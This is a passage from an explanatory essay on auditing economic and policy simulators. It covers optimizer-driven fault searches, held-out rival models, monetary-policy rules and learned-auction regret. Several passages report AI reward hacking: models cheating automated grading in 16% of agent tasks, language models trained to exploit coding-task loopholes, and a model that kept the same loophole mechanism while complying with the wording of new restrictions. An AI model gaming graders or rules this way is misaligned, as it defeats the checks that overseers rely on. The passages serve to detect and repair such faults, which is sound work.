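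A direct test would let agents buy and sell wood and stone on an outside market at fixed prices, so that one agent's purchases no longer affected another's income. If the two elasticities then nearly matched, trade would explain most of the gap between them. If the planner's lead over the Saez tax also disappeared after re-optimization, that lead would depend on trade too.

### Testing whether the best policy depends on an input

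Because re-optimizing is expensive, a quick way to tell when it is worthwhile would be useful. Munson, Dey and Mak (2026), in *Environmental policy in the context of complex systems*, propose a statistical test. Let x be the policy, θ an uncertain input and f the score. Suppose that

f(x, θ) = g₁(x) + g₂(θ)

Changing θ then raises or lowers every policy's score by the same amount, so the best policy and its gain over the status quo stay the same. The test looks for an additional term, g₃(x, θ), through which the input changes the effect of the policy:

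1. Choose combinations of policies and inputs that cover their ranges, about ten for each variable.
2. Run the simulation repeatedly at each combination and average the scores.
3. Fit two Gaussian processes, flexible statistical models that work with few data points, one without g₃ and one with it.
4. Calculate Λ = 2(l₁ − l₀), where l₀ and l₁ are the log-likelihoods without and with g₃. A large Λ is evidence of an interaction.

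Munson and colleagues applied the test to a version of Sugarscape in which harvesting and eating sugar causes pollution. The policies were a cap on harvesting in polluted cells, a tax on trading sugar and a tax on consuming it. The researchers tested three inputs against three objectives: average welfare, survival and equality. Each test used 40 combinations, with 150 runs per combination, and generating the data took almost 11.5 hours.

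With four variables, a Λ above about 9.5 is significant at the 5% level. Seven of the nine tests gave values of 90 or more. The exceptions were the tests for an effect of the agents' minimum starting wealth on the best policies for survival (7.1) and for equality (0.6). With only 40 combinations, these two results are weak evidence that starting wealth has no effect.

A significant result means only that the best policy may change. Suppose the score is θ · h(x), with θ always positive. Doubling θ doubles every policy's gain, so the test would detect an interaction even though the same policy remains best. Munson and colleagues ran their policy searches at a single pollution rate, so they don't report how much the best policy changes with that rate. The test can help decide where to re-optimize, but it can't replace re-optimizing.

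Their results also show why the auditor's list should include assumptions about scoring. The policy that minimized inequality reached a Gini index of 0.16, but only 1% of the agents survived. The policy that maximized survival kept 13% alive, with a Gini index of 0.39. Both indices cover only survivors. If the dead count as having zero welfare, the ranking reverses, with an index of about 0.99 under the first policy and 0.92 under the second.

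### Explaining a neural planner

The AI Economist publishes an average tax schedule, but its planner is a neural network that sets new rates every year based on prices, incomes and what each agent owns. If the auditor changes the agents, these inputs change, and the network may set different taxes even though its weights are frozen. Trott and colleagues note that the same thing happened when they rescored their pandemic policies.

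The auditor should therefore also rescore a fixed table of the planner's average rates. If the table keeps most of the gain, a government could enact it without the network. If it loses the gain, the benefit depends on the network's yearly adjustments, which the average rates don't show.

Trott and colleagues made their pandemic planner easier to interpret by using a model with one visible weight for each pair of input and restriction level. As expected, the weights favoured stricter rules when infections rose and looser rules when more people had recovered or been vaccinated. They also strongly favoured looser rules as time passed. Trott and colleagues suggest that a designer might limit or remove the time input.

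Every training run began on 22 March 2020, so the planner could have learned the timetable of one simulated epidemic. An auditor could remove the time input, retrain the planner and see how much of the gain remains.

An auditor can't read a deep network's weights in this way. Trott and colleagues warn that plausible explanations of such a network may fail on new data, so the auditor should test any explanation by changing the assumption it relies on. For example, someone might attribute the AI Economist's high taxes on middle incomes to the trade in wood and stone. If those rates stayed high after the policy was re-optimized with fixed prices, the explanation would be wrong.

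## Using the optimizer to search for faults in the simulated agents

The checks above start from a policy that a planner has already chosen. An auditor can also run the optimizer before anyone proposes a policy, to find faults. The auditor gives it a goal that no correct simulator would let it reach, such as raising revenue by renaming a tax. If the score rises anyway, the simulator probably contains a mistake, and the policy that raised the score helps the auditor find it.

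### Searches that broke simulation models

In *Active Nonlinear Tests (ANTs) of Complex Simulation Models*, Miller (1998) used an optimizer to try to "break" the conclusions of World3, a model of the world economy and environment built by Dennis Meadows's team for the Club of Rome. American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* compares diagrams of such models to the plan of an oil refinery, with tanks, pipes and valves whose settings depend on levels elsewhere. In such a model, two small changes can have a large effect together even if neither matters alone.

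Testing one parameter at a time misses such effects, but 20 uncertain parameters that can each be low, medium or high have about 3.5 billion combinations, too many to run. Miller instead used a genetic algorithm to search for settings that overturned the model's conclusions. The algorithm repeatedly keeps the best candidates and recombines them. It found what Miller describes as small but powerful nonlinear effects that may reveal weaknesses in World3.

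An auditor could test a proposed tax in the same way, by holding the tax fixed and searching for the parameter values that give the smallest gain while still fitting the data. The random draws described earlier can miss a rare combination of values that turns the gain into a loss.

Other researchers found faults by accident. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 cases in which evolutionary search surprised the people running it. In one case, from 1997, Robert Feldt was evolving software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied so much force that its value became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, so the simulator recorded a perfectly gentle landing. The experience led Feldt to propose evolutionary search as a way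 to test software.

Lehman and colleagues chose their cases from 90 submissions, so the collection can't show how common such faults are. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) reports a rate for a different kind of environment, automatically graded tasks for testing AI agents. Leading models could cheat the grading in 323 of 1,968 tasks (16%) without seeing the grading code.

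### A tax change that should have no effect

A deliberate search for faults can follow these steps:

1. Choose an objective that a correct simulator cannot improve, or one with a known maximum.
2. Run the optimizer at least as hard as the later policy search will.
3. Rescore the winning policy on new random seeds to rule out luck, and inspect what happens under it.
4. Reproduce the win in the smallest case that still shows it.
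5. Decide whether it is a simulator fault, a flaw in the rule or a real finding.
6. Repair the cause, repeat the earlier tests and search again.

Some of the limits come from accounting. For example, tax revenue can't exceed total income, and households can't hold more coins than the simulator has created. Theory also sets limits, so a planner that clearly beat the optimal Saez tax in the AI Economist's one-step economy would have found a fault.

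Changing who hands over a tax is another useful test. Suppose an employer spends 100 coins on each hour of work, of which 70 go to the worker and 30 to the government. The employer pays tax at a rate s on top of the wage, and the worker pays tax at a rate t out of it. The split stays the same as long as

wage = 100 / (1 + s) and t = 1 − 0.7 · (1 + s)

| Employer's rate | Wage | Worker's rate | Take-home pay | Revenue |
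|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 30% | 70 | 30 |
| 25% | 80 | 12.5% | 70 | 30 |
| 42.9% | 70 | 0% | 70 | 30 |

If wages adjust freely and people care only about money and effort, these three taxes are equivalent. An auditor can set the planner to maximize revenue and let it choose any of the three, but under these assumptions the choice cannot increase revenue.

Now suppose a fault makes the simulated workers respond to their own tax rate instead of their take-home pay, so that they work 50(1 − t) hours a week at a tax rate of t. They work 35 hours when their rate is 30% and 50 hours when it is zero. The planner therefore moves the whole tax to the employer, which raises simulated revenue by 43% even though workers' take-home pay per hour is unchanged.

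To find the cause, the auditor can reduce the simulation to one worker, one week and two versions of the tax. If the worker still chooses different hours, the fault is in that choice, not in trade, saving or the behaviour of other agents. The auditor can fix it by making hours depend on take-home pay.

A scoring fault would produce different evidence. Suppose a program used *LLM Economist*'s inverse-income weights but counted only the wage as income. Moving the tax to the employer would then cut recorded income from 100 to 70 per hour. The welfare score would rise by 43% even though hours, take-home pay and revenue stayed the same.

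Real workers might respond to this change because a deduction on a payslip is easier to notice than a tax the employer pays, and because wages can take years to adjust. If the simulator assumes rational workers and flexible wages, any gain from the change indicates a fault. If language models are meant to imitate real workers, the auditor has to compare the size of their response with evidence from real changes of this kind.

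### Finding more than the most profitable fault

Repeating a search often produces the same fault again. Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*. At the games company Electronic Arts, they trained agents to find weaknesses in the computer-controlled goalie of an ice hockey game. In 20 runs with different random seeds, every agent learned one of two ways to score.

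To make each new agent find a different strategy, the researchers then recorded the type and position of the winning shot after every run and gave later agents no reward for the same type of shot within two metres of it. Such searches found the original two strategies and eight more. Six of the strategies from the method's first use matched exploits that human testers had discovered in sessions lasting hours.

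In a tax simulation, an auditor could withhold the reward from any schedule whose rates are all within five percentage points of those in an earlier winning schedule. This would force the planner to try other schedules, but even very different ones can score well because of the same faulty line of code. The auditor would still have to group the winning schedules by the fault that raised their scores.

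The optimizer can also take the place of a simulated taxpayer. The retraining test described earlier checks whether an agent can do better under one finished policy. *Learning from the Test* (2026) searches more widely, training "challenger" agents to find starting situations in which a learned agent falls short of the best it could do. In MountainCar, where a car has to rock back and forth to escape a valley, the most effective type of challenger found an average of 3,752 such failures, compared with 1,243 for a type trained by imitation. The paper also divides the starting situations into a grid and counts the cells with at least one failure, so that near-identical cases are not mistaken for separate faults.

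A challenger in a tax simulator could start with high or low skill, large savings, or an income just below a bracket threshold. If the challenger often got more utility than the original agent, the simulated taxpayers would not be playing their best response.

The agent that performs best is not always the best tester. In some environments in *Learning from the Test*, another type of challenger earned the highest rewards but found fewer failures. *Bayesian Optimization-based Search for Agent Control in Automated Game Testing* (2025) makes a similar point about games and warns that faults in an unfinished game can break the learning process. An auditor should therefore try several kinds of optimizer, including simple random search.

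### Deciding what a surprising win means

A win comes from a simulator fault if it depends on something that could not happen in reality, such as a huge force that the simulator records as zero. If real people could win the same way but doing so would defeat the rule's purpose, the rule has a flaw. A win that is possible in reality and serves the rule's purpose may be a real finding.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes examples that are easy to misclassify. A learned controller kept the plasma in a fusion reactor stable by using magnetic coils intended for another purpose. This worked on the real machine, so it was not a simulator fault. But the objective did not include a limit on mechanical strain, and the controller strained the equipment enough that the physicists asked the researchers not to do it again. By contrast, when the Go program AlphaGo played "Move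 37" against Lee Sedol in 2016, some experts thought the operator had made a mistake, but the move helped win the game, and such moves later became part of human play.

Whether a problem counts as a fault in the environment or in the objective sometimes depends on how researchers fix it. In a combat simulation based on the game StarCraft II, agents learned to run out of the area where the learning program controlled them. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought well. The researchers changed the boundary, which treats the problem as a fault in the environment. Dharna and colleagues note that penalizing the agents for leaving would have treated it as a flaw in the objective.

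Optimization can find real flaws in rules as well as faults in the simulator. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) took 32 real regulations with gaps that later amendments or court decisions had addressed, and removed those fixes. They trained a language model to score well under the earlier rules without asking it to look for gaps. A second language model acted as the simulator. It converted each written plan into a set of permitted actions and calculated the outcome.

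The trained model rediscovered 61.25% of the known gaps on average, and 90.85% of the strategies it found matched one of them. A language model judged the matches and agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 test pairs. Most winning strategies therefore targeted real flaws in the rules, but a match doesn't show that the simulator scored the plan correctly. Before this training, the model recovered 53.75% of the gaps with the same number of samples, so much of the success may come from text about these regulations in its earlier training data.

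Liu and colleagues also tested whether the model was anticipating how the simulator would score plans. They formed 441 pairs of plans, each pair written for the same prompt, with only one plan in each having earned a positive score. They asked the model which plan would score higher, showing each pair in both orders. It was right 53.7% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Its accuracy was 66.0% when the successful plan came first and 41.5% when it came second, so its answers depended heavily on the order.

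Liu and colleagues treat this as evidence that the strategies are not simply a product of the simulator's quirks. The evidence is weak, because trial and error can exploit a fault that the optimizer cannot predict. Feldt's evolutionary search, for example, exploited an overflow although it had no representation of how computers store numbers. Human reviewers checked more directly whether the simulator had read the plans correctly. When it had recorded at least one action, they accepted its reading in 85.9% of their judgements. This supports most of the scores, but some wins could still come from misreadings.

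### Repairs that redirect the search

Repairing one fault often exposes another. Lehman and colleagues describe a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search put every atom at the same point. The physicists corrected their energy model, but the next search broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek that Dharna and colleagues recount, the hiders first won by running away forever. After the researchers enclosed the playing area, the seekers learned to ride on top of boxes and the hiders learned to push ramps through the walls.

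Later faults can also be harder to notice. Liu and colleagues extended training from 10 to 100 rounds in five environments, adding a new restriction after each successful exploit, and the model kept finding new strategies. Some later strategies used the same mechanism as before but complied with the wording of the new restriction. Similarly, if a tax simulator is only partly repaired, the optimizer could go from producing absurd false gains to producing believable ones.

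The payroll example gives a reason to fix the fault in the simulated agents instead of banning the policies that exploit it. Banning a worker's rate of zero would stop the most extreme policy, but the planner would switch to a rate of 1% and still gain about 41%. Making workers' hours depend on take-home pay removes the gain at every rate.

It also helps to keep searching after the first repair. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) found that alternating attacks and repairs exposed faults that a single round of repair missed. Repairs made with weaker models also made stronger attackers succeed less often, though they did not stop them entirely. Repairs can also break honest solutions, so *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* uses a separate agent to check that an honest solution still works after each repair. The equivalent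 for a tax simulator is to check after every repair that the simulator still fits past data and gives the right answer in cases with a known solution.

### What a search without wins can show

A search that finds nothing may have missed a fault. If a fault turns up in 10% of runs, there is a 12% chance that 20 runs will all miss it, and it takes 29 runs to bring that chance below 5%. The chance of missing it can be higher, because every run may exploit a more rewarding fault instead, as happened with the two hockey shots.

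Repeated runs also differ greatly in how long they take to find an exploit. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained language models on coding tasks with known loopholes and recorded how long each model took to exploit them in at least half of its attempts. They used five runs to predict the median time for five others with identical settings, and the prediction was off by an average of 24%. A search that stops early may therefore miss an exploit that it would have found later.

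An inspection can miss many faults. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that its developers audited their training environments before training a group of AI agents, but still made 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during the run.

A search that finds no exploit after a repair is also weak evidence that the repair worked. Fuchs and colleagues found that two searches of the same unrepaired game produced partly different strategies. Replaying the old agent is inconclusive too, because any small change to the goalie can make the agent fail. Fuchs and colleagues recommend having a person imitate the original exploit. In a tax simulator, the auditor can instead rerun the minimal case, which doesn't depend on a trained agent.

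An auditor can measure how sensitive a search is by planting known faults in a copy of the simulator, much as Liu and colleagues restored gaps in old regulations. If the search finds only six of ten planted faults, finding none in the original simulator is weak evidence that it has none. Even a search that finds all ten might miss unknown faults, because they may be harder to find.

### Repairing a simulator until it looks right

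Builders who investigate only surprising results will miss errors that produce the results they expect. They may also mistake a correct but unfamiliar result for an error and "fix" it, as they might have done with AlphaGo's Move 37. After enough of these fixes, the simulator may produce whatever results its builders already expected, and those results would no longer be independent evidence for what they believe.

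To limit this, the auditor can require a reason for each repair that doesn't depend on whether the policy looks sensible. Valid reasons include broken accounting, an agent that is not at its best response, and a conflict with data. A win that nobody can explain should stay in the record, marked as unexplained. The auditor can also keep some past data out of the repair process, then use it to check whether the repairs improved the simulator's predictions or only made its policies look more familiar.

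The auditor should also search for unexpectedly low scores. A planner that maximizes welfare finds faults that make policies look too good, and repairing only those would leave the faults that make good policies look bad. In the payroll example, setting the planner to minimize revenue would test for these remaining faults, since every version of the tax should raise the same amount.

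## Re-testing the policy on independently built simulators

A simulator's builders can repair only the faults they recognize. They may miss a mistake in their own theory of how people behave, and a policy that depends on it can pass every internal check. A harder test is to run the policy in a held-out simulator that a different team built and that wasn't used to choose the policy. A gain that comes from a quirk of the first simulator should shrink or disappear in the second.

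### The held-out test

1. Freeze the policy, along with any forecasts or network weights it relies on.
2. Run it in the held-out simulator until the agents have adapted, and do the same with the status quo policy.
3. Compare the gain there with the original gain.

If a policy gains 12% in the simulator it was optimized in but only 5% in an independently built one, it has kept about 40% of its gain. Some decline is normal, because the optimizer's curse inflates only the first score.

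Both simulators must be able to represent the policy. An interest-rate rule that reacts to inflation and output will run in almost any macroeconomic model. The AI Economist's neural planner takes the prices of wood and stone as inputs, so an auditor would first have to convert the planner into a table of tax rates.

Two simulators built by the same team can share mistakes because modellers who work together tend to leave out the same things. Simulators based on the same theory, for example that taxpayers plan ahead perfectly, are both wrong wherever the theory is wrong. Fitting both to the same dataset reproduces its chance patterns in each, and copying code copies its bugs. A held-out simulator should therefore be built by different people, with a different theory of behaviour, different data and separately written code. New random seeds change none of these, and new parameter draws keep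 the same equations. Splitting one dataset or swapping one language model for another also leaves most of the simulator unchanged.

### Reading gains across four simulators

Suppose a planner proposes a complicated tax, and an official proposes a simpler one. The table gives invented numbers for each tax's welfare gain in each simulator, as a percentage of that simulator's status quo welfare.

| | Original simulator | Held-out 1 | Held-out 2 | Held-out 3 |
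|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's tax | 12 | 5 | 4 | −6 |
| Simpler tax | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The planner maximized the score in the first simulator, so results from that simulator shouldn't count. In the three held-out simulators, the planner's tax gains 1% on average and the simpler tax gains 3%. The planner's tax loses 6% in its worst case, compared with a 2% gain for the simpler tax. Averaged over all four simulators, both taxes gain 3.75%.

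The planner's tax ranks first by only one point in two of the three held-out simulators, and it trails by eight points in the third. Counting wins would hide the size of that loss. The auditor can also investigate why the rank changed. Perhaps only the third simulator lets taxpayers move their savings abroad.

### Interest-rate rules in rival models

Economists have run tests like this on monetary policy for decades. Central banks steer the economy by raising or lowering a short-term interest rate, and a simple rule for doing so is

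i_t = ρ · i_(t−1) + (1 − ρ) · π_t + α · π_t + β · y_t

where i_t is the interest rate in quarter t, π_t is inflation over the past year and y_t is the output gap, the difference between actual output and the level the economy can sustain. The larger ρ is, the more the new rate depends on the previous one.

Levin, Wieland and Williams (1999), in *Robustness of Simple Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty*, tested rules in four models of the US economy. They found that a rule with ρ = 1 tuned to one model came very close to the best attainable results in each of the other three. More complicated rules could be fitted more closely to one model but typically performed poorly in the others.

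All four models assumed rational expectations, meaning that people's forecasts are as good as the model itself allows. The economist Thomas Sargent suggested that the comforting result might mainly reflect how close the models were to one another. Levin and Williams (2003), in *Robust Monetary Policy with Competing Reference Models*, therefore compared three models with very different theories of behaviour. In the forward-looking model, spending and prices depend on what people expect to happen. In the backward-looking model, they depend only on the past. The third model mixes the two. Levin and Williams tuned a rule to each model by minimizing the loss

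L = Var(inflation) + λ · Var(output gap) + φ · Var(change in interest rate)

and then ran it in the other two. The table shows how far each rule's loss exceeded the lowest attainable loss in each model, for λ = 1 and φ = 0.5. In the last row, the rule minimizes the average loss across all three.

| Rule tuned to | Forward-looking model | Mixed model | Backward-looking model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-looking model | 4% | 48% | unstable |
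| Mixed model | 24% | 10% | 581% |
| Backward-looking model | 50% | 32% | 1% |
| All three | 26% | 15% | 12% |

For comparison, the US economy's loss by this measure was about 125% higher in the 1970s than in the 1990s. Levin and Williams would accept an excess of 25% or even 50%, but not one far above 100%.

Most of the trouble comes from ρ. The rule tuned to the forward-looking model sets it at 1.5, so a rise in the interest rate leads to ever larger rises unless inflation or output falls. People in that model anticipate those rises and cut their spending at once, so the large rises never have to happen. In the backward-looking model people don't anticipate them, so the rate keeps climbing and the economy swings more and more widely. The rule tuned to the backward-looking model sets ρ at only 0.1.

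Varying the parameters of a single model would not have revealed this. Levin and Williams describe work by Marc Giannoni, who looked for rules that were robust to uncertainty about the forward-looking model's parameters. His rules involved even more smoothing than the optimal one, and such rules make the backward-looking model unstable. Protecting the rule against parameter errors had made it more dependent on the forward-looking model's theory being correct.

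### The rules that held up

The compromise rule in the last row has a ρ of 0.6. Adding three more terms to it left its average excess loss at 17%, because details that help in one model tend not to help in the others. Levin and Williams had tuned the rule to all three models, so they also tested it in five others. Its loss in those five exceeded the lowest attainable by 5% to 52%, and the average of 37% was about twice the figure for the original three. They call this performance "reasonable (although not stellar)".

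The 5% result came from a model that closely resembles the backward-looking one, so it is the weakest of the five tests. Four of the five models had also appeared in Levin and Williams's earlier studies, which may have influenced the type of rule they considered. The compromise works only if the central bank cares about output. When Levin and Williams set λ to zero, the excess in the five models ranged from 56% to 190%.

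Levin, Wieland and Williams (2003), in *The Performance of Forecast-Based Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty*, studied rules that react to forecasts of inflation. They compared each rule with the best simple rule that used no forecasts and moved the interest rate no more than the rule being tested. With λ = 1/3, a rule tuned to a model with very persistent inflation had a loss 831% above this benchmark in a small forward-looking model. A rule tuned to the small model had a loss 174% above the benchmark in the model with persistent inflation.

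They also took ten rules from earlier research and ran them in five models. Eight of the rules permitted multiple equilibria in at least one model, which means that inflation could jump for no reason except that people expected it to. The other two avoided this problem but stabilized the economy poorly. The rule that held up was

i_t = i_(t−1) + 0.4 · (forecast inflation − target) + 0.4 · y_t

with a forecast for one year ahead. For λ of 1/3 or 1, its loss was at most 20% above the benchmark in all five models. With λ at 3, the largest excess was 48%, and with λ at zero it was 379%. Levin and colleagues used all five models to find this rule, so its good results are not held-out results. It also has a ρ of 1, and Levin and Williams report that rules with that value typically make the backward-looking model unstable.

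A rule that uses forecasts gets better information than it would have in reality if those forecasts come from the held-out model. For λ = 1, one rule's loss in two other models was 4% below and 3% above the benchmark when it used each model's own forecasts, but 11% and 32% above when it used forecasts from the model it was developed in. Most of the other comparisons showed a similar deterioration, though a few went the other way. An auditor who freezes a planner should therefore freeze its forecasting method too.

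None of these studies compares a rule with the status quo, which is the comparison a government needs. A rule that performs 40% worse than the best attainable rule could still be much better than the current one.

### Testing on dozens of models

Modellers can now run such tests on a much larger scale. The *Macroeconomic Model Data Base (MMB)*, an archive at the Frankfurt research institute IMFS, puts more than 160 macroeconomic models on a common platform, with code for replicating each one. Dück and Verona (2023), in *Robust frequency-based monetary policy rules*, used 29 of its US models. When they tuned a rule to each model separately to stabilize inflation, the average reaction to inflation (α in a slightly different rule) was 2.2. When they tuned a single rule to all 29, the reaction was only 0.9. A strong reaction that works well in one model may do harm in others.

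However, Dück and Verona note that these models "share antecedents and the same methodological core", so 29 models do not amount to 29 independent tests. Suppose every simulator's estimate of a gain has a shared error with a standard deviation of 3 points and a separate error of 4 points. The total error of one simulator is 5 points. The average of K simulators has an error of

√(3² + 4²/K)

which is 3.6 points for four simulators and 3.1 for 29. No number of similar simulators can bring it below 3. One simulator with a different theory of behaviour can reveal more than twenty-five additional variants of the same theory, as the backward-looking model did for rules with ρ = 1.

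### Ranking Ebola interventions

Simulators can differ widely in their predictions of the size of a problem and still lead to similar recommendations. In *Essential information*, Li, Bjørnstad and colleagues (2017) recoded 37 published Ebola models and ran each with ten initial cases in a population of 10,000. Without intervention, the models predicted between 184 and 9,887 cases. The researchers then tried five interventions in every model, assuming that each changed the rate it targeted by 30%.

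| Intervention | Models in which it left the fewest cases |
|---|---|
| Less transmission at funerals | 22 |
| Less transmission in the community | 10 |
| Lower fatality rate | 3 |
| Less transmission in hospitals | 2 |
| More patients in hospital | 0 |

Reducing community transmission ranked first in fewer models than reducing funeral transmission, but it ranked in the top two in 33 models, while reducing funeral transmission did so in 29. A health ministry that wanted to avoid a poor choice might therefore prefer to reduce community transmission.

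The count of 22 also includes models that do not explicitly represent funerals. Reducing funeral transmission came first in every model with neither funerals nor hospitals, and in four of the five with hospitals but no funerals. Li and colleagues had to decide themselves how safer funerals would change the equations in these models, and they acknowledge that such choices may make the comparison less fair. Reducing community transmission was best in six of the eight models with both funerals and hospitals, so the result from most of the most detailed models differed from the majority vote.

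The ranking also depends on the assumed 30%. If a campaign could halve community transmission while the other interventions stayed at 30%, it would come first in 32 of the 37 models. Testing on held-out simulators cannot correct this assumption, because the auditor imposes it on all of them.

Li and colleagues also calculated the value of information, the expected improvement from learning which model is right before choosing an intervention. Resolving all the uncertainty would reduce cases by 11%. Learning only the right model structure, such as whether to represent funerals, would reduce cases by 9%, and learning only whether caseloads would be high or low, the main focus of public debate, would reduce cases by 1%.

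This is encouraging for policymakers who choose from a short list that experts drew up. It is weaker evidence about policies that a planner produces, because nobody had optimized these five interventions against any of the 37 models.

### Stronger bidders in learned auctions

Sometimes an auditor can keep the rules of a simulation and replace only the agents with more capable ones. Learned auctions are a good example. The seller would like bidders to report honestly what each item is worth to them, but a bidder may be able to gain by lying. The largest possible gain is called regret:

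regret = max over all bids b of [utility from bidding b] − [utility from bidding honestly]

*Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (2017) introduced RegretNet, a neural network that learns who should win an auction and what they should pay. Training rewards revenue and penalizes regret, which is how much a bidder could gain by lying about their values. Nobody can check every possible lie, so the program searches for profitable ones by starting from some bids and improving them in small steps using gradients. If this search misses a profitable lie, the auction appears less vulnerable to lying than it is.

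Curry, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks*, measured how much such a search misses. They trained modified versions of RegretNet for one or two bidders and two items, using 25 search steps during training and 1,000 in the test. They then used integer programming to calculate the exact maximum gain from lying. The 1,000-step search found between 53% and 84% of that maximum, depending on the auction.

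Calculating regret exactly is too slow for large auctions, so in *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret*, You, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) swapped the search settings of three learned auctions with three bidders and ten items. The table gives regret in thousandths of the unit used for the bidders' valuations.

| Search settings from | Regret found in RegretNet | Regret found in ALGnet | Regret found in RegretFormer |
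|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 1.62 | 4.78 | 10.59 |
| ALGnet | 0.40 | 1.56 | 144.02 |
| RegretFormer | 1.55 | 3.89 | 5.17 |

RegretFormer's regret was 28 times as high under ALGnet's search as under its own. ALGnet's regret tripled under RegretNet's search, while neither of the other searches found more regret in RegretNet than its own search had. RegretNet's search uses the most computation, with 1,000 starting bids and 2,000 steps, but ALGnet's search found far more regret in RegretFormer by taking steps a hundredth of the size. An auditor should therefore try several kinds of search.

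RegretFormer had passed an earlier test of this type. *Optimal-er Auctions through Attention* (2022) tested it with lies found against two other networks and reported no evidence that its regret had been underestimated. But those lies also came from gradient searches, which may have missed the same opportunities to profit from lying.

A search is more trustworthy once additional computation stops increasing the regret it finds. For ALGnet with 300 starting bids, You and colleagues found a regret of 0.14 thousandths after 100 steps, 1.56 after 300, 4.63 after 1,000 and 4.67 after 2,000. The longest run took 14 hours. They also suggest a check that takes little computation: changing the bid on one item at a time. The largest gain from such a change is a lower bound on the true regret, so a search that finds less has failed.

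An auditor who retrains simulated taxpayers while keeping the tax policy fixed can likewise give them different learning methods and more computing time. If they find a new way to pay less, it certainly exists as long as the code matches the law, though real taxpayers might not find it. By contrast, a bad result in a rival economic model may come from an error in that model.

### Keeping one simulator sealed

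A simulator is held out only as long as its results don't influence the design. Suppose a designer tests ten versions of a tax in it and keeps the one that scores highest. If all ten are equally good and their scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 4 points, the winner's score will be about 6 points too high on average, by the same arithmetic as for the optimizer's curse. The bias would be smaller if the versions were similar, because their errors would be similar too. The temptation to do this is strong because, as Rawat observes, reinforcement learning researchers own their simulators and can generate millions of runs at negligible cost.

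These rules limit the damage:

1. Choose the sealed simulator before the search begins, and have someone outside the design team keep it.
2. Check in advance that it reproduces the results of the status quo policy.
3. Write down what counts as passing, for example a positive gain that is at least half the original.
4. Have the keeper run the frozen policy once and publish the result, whatever it is.
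5. If the designers revise the policy in response, treat that simulator as part of the training set and find another for the next test.

The designers can use other rival simulators during the search, as Levin and Williams did with their first three models. This should produce a more robust policy, but the designers can then measure how well it transfers only on the sealed simulator.

The choice of simulators also affects the result. Dück and Verona ranked nine euro-area models by how well they matched the data. A rule tuned to stabilize inflation in the best three models had a reaction to inflation of 1.0, compared with 0.7 for a rule tuned to the worst three. An auditor who saw such results before choosing the models could choose the ones that gave a preferred answer.

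### Acting on disagreement

A policy may fail in a held-out simulator because that simulator is wrong. Many economists would object to the backward-looking model, for instance, because people think about the future. But excluding or repairing a simulator requires a reason that doesn't depend on the policy's result, such as the simulator's poor predictions of past reforms.

A doubtful simulator can still matter if the possible loss is large. In the example with two taxes, the planner's tax is one point better in the first two held-out simulators and eight points worse in the third. The simpler tax has the higher expected gain if the third simulator has more than a one-in-nine chance of being right.

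Levin and Williams suggest finding a compromise with a method they call fault tolerance. The analyst changes one setting of the policy at a time and records how quickly the results worsen in each model. If they worsen slowly in one model and quickly in another, the analyst can move the policy towards what works in the second without making results much worse in the first. Reducing ρ from 1.5 to 0.6, along with changes to the other two coefficients, raised the excess loss in the forward-looking model from 4% to 26% and prevented instability in the backward-looking one. If results worsen quickly in both models and the best settings are far apart, no compromise will do well in both.

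Choosing the policy with the best worst case is risky because one simulator can dominate the choice. When Levin and Williams minimized the largest loss in any of their three models, the mixed model dominated because its losses are high under every rule. The resulting rule was 89% worse than the best attainable in the backward-looking model, compared with 12% for the rule that minimized the average loss. Comparing gains over the status quo, instead of raw scores, keeps a simulator from dominating just because its economy is more volatile.

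If the gain is positive in every simulator but varies in size, the government can plan its budget around the smallest estimate. If the gain changes sign between simulators, the auditor should find out which assumption is responsible and whether data could test it. For the interest-rate rules, that would mean studying how much households and firms react to rate changes before they happen. Until such evidence exists, a policy that produces a smaller gain, but does so in every simulator, is usually the safer choice.

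## Limiting how far the new policy departs from the current one

A policy that performs better than the current one in every available simulator can still fail in practice if the simulators all share an error. A government can reduce this risk by staying close to the current policy, whose real results have been recorded. Simulators usually predict the effects of small departures from a known policy better than those of large ones, so a radical reform needs a larger simulated gain than a modest one to be credible.

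### A gain larger than the possible error

Once enough runs have averaged out the noise, a simulated gain is wrong only by the difference between the simulator's errors for the new policy τ and the status quo τ₀. Suppose that difference grows from zero by at most L for each unit of distance d between the two policies:

|error(τ) − error(τ₀)| ≤ L · d

The true gain then cannot be lower than

simulated gain − L · d

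A change is therefore safe if its simulated gain exceeds L · d, provided that L is right.

In the tax example with the straight-line model of income, the current rate of 30% raises 0.251, and the planner picks a rate of 85% without a limit. Suppose the government caps the rate at 50%. Simulated revenue is still rising at that point, so the planner chooses the cap. The capped tax raises 0.359 in the simulator and 0.354 in reality. The 85% tax scores higher in the simulator but really raises only 0.329. If L is 0.002 per percentage point, the allowance for a 20-point change is 0.040, well below the simulated gain of 0.108.

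A cap can also be too tight. With a limit of 35%, the tax would raise only 0.282, less than the badly chosen 85% tax.

### Where L can come from

For tax rates between 20% and 40%, the range used in the past, the simulator's error never exceeds 0.0001 per point of distance from the current rate. At 85%, the error is 0.0019 per point, about twenty times as much. A government that estimated L from past rates would have approved the 85% tax, expecting a guaranteed gain of about 0.175, more than twice the true gain of 0.078.

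Evidence about L should therefore come from changes as large as the proposed one. An analyst can compare the simulator's predictions for past reforms with what happened. If a prediction was off by 3 welfare points for a reform at a distance of 10, L is at least 0.3. But few countries have had many comparable reforms, and the error for the next one may be larger, so analysts usually have to choose L by judgement.

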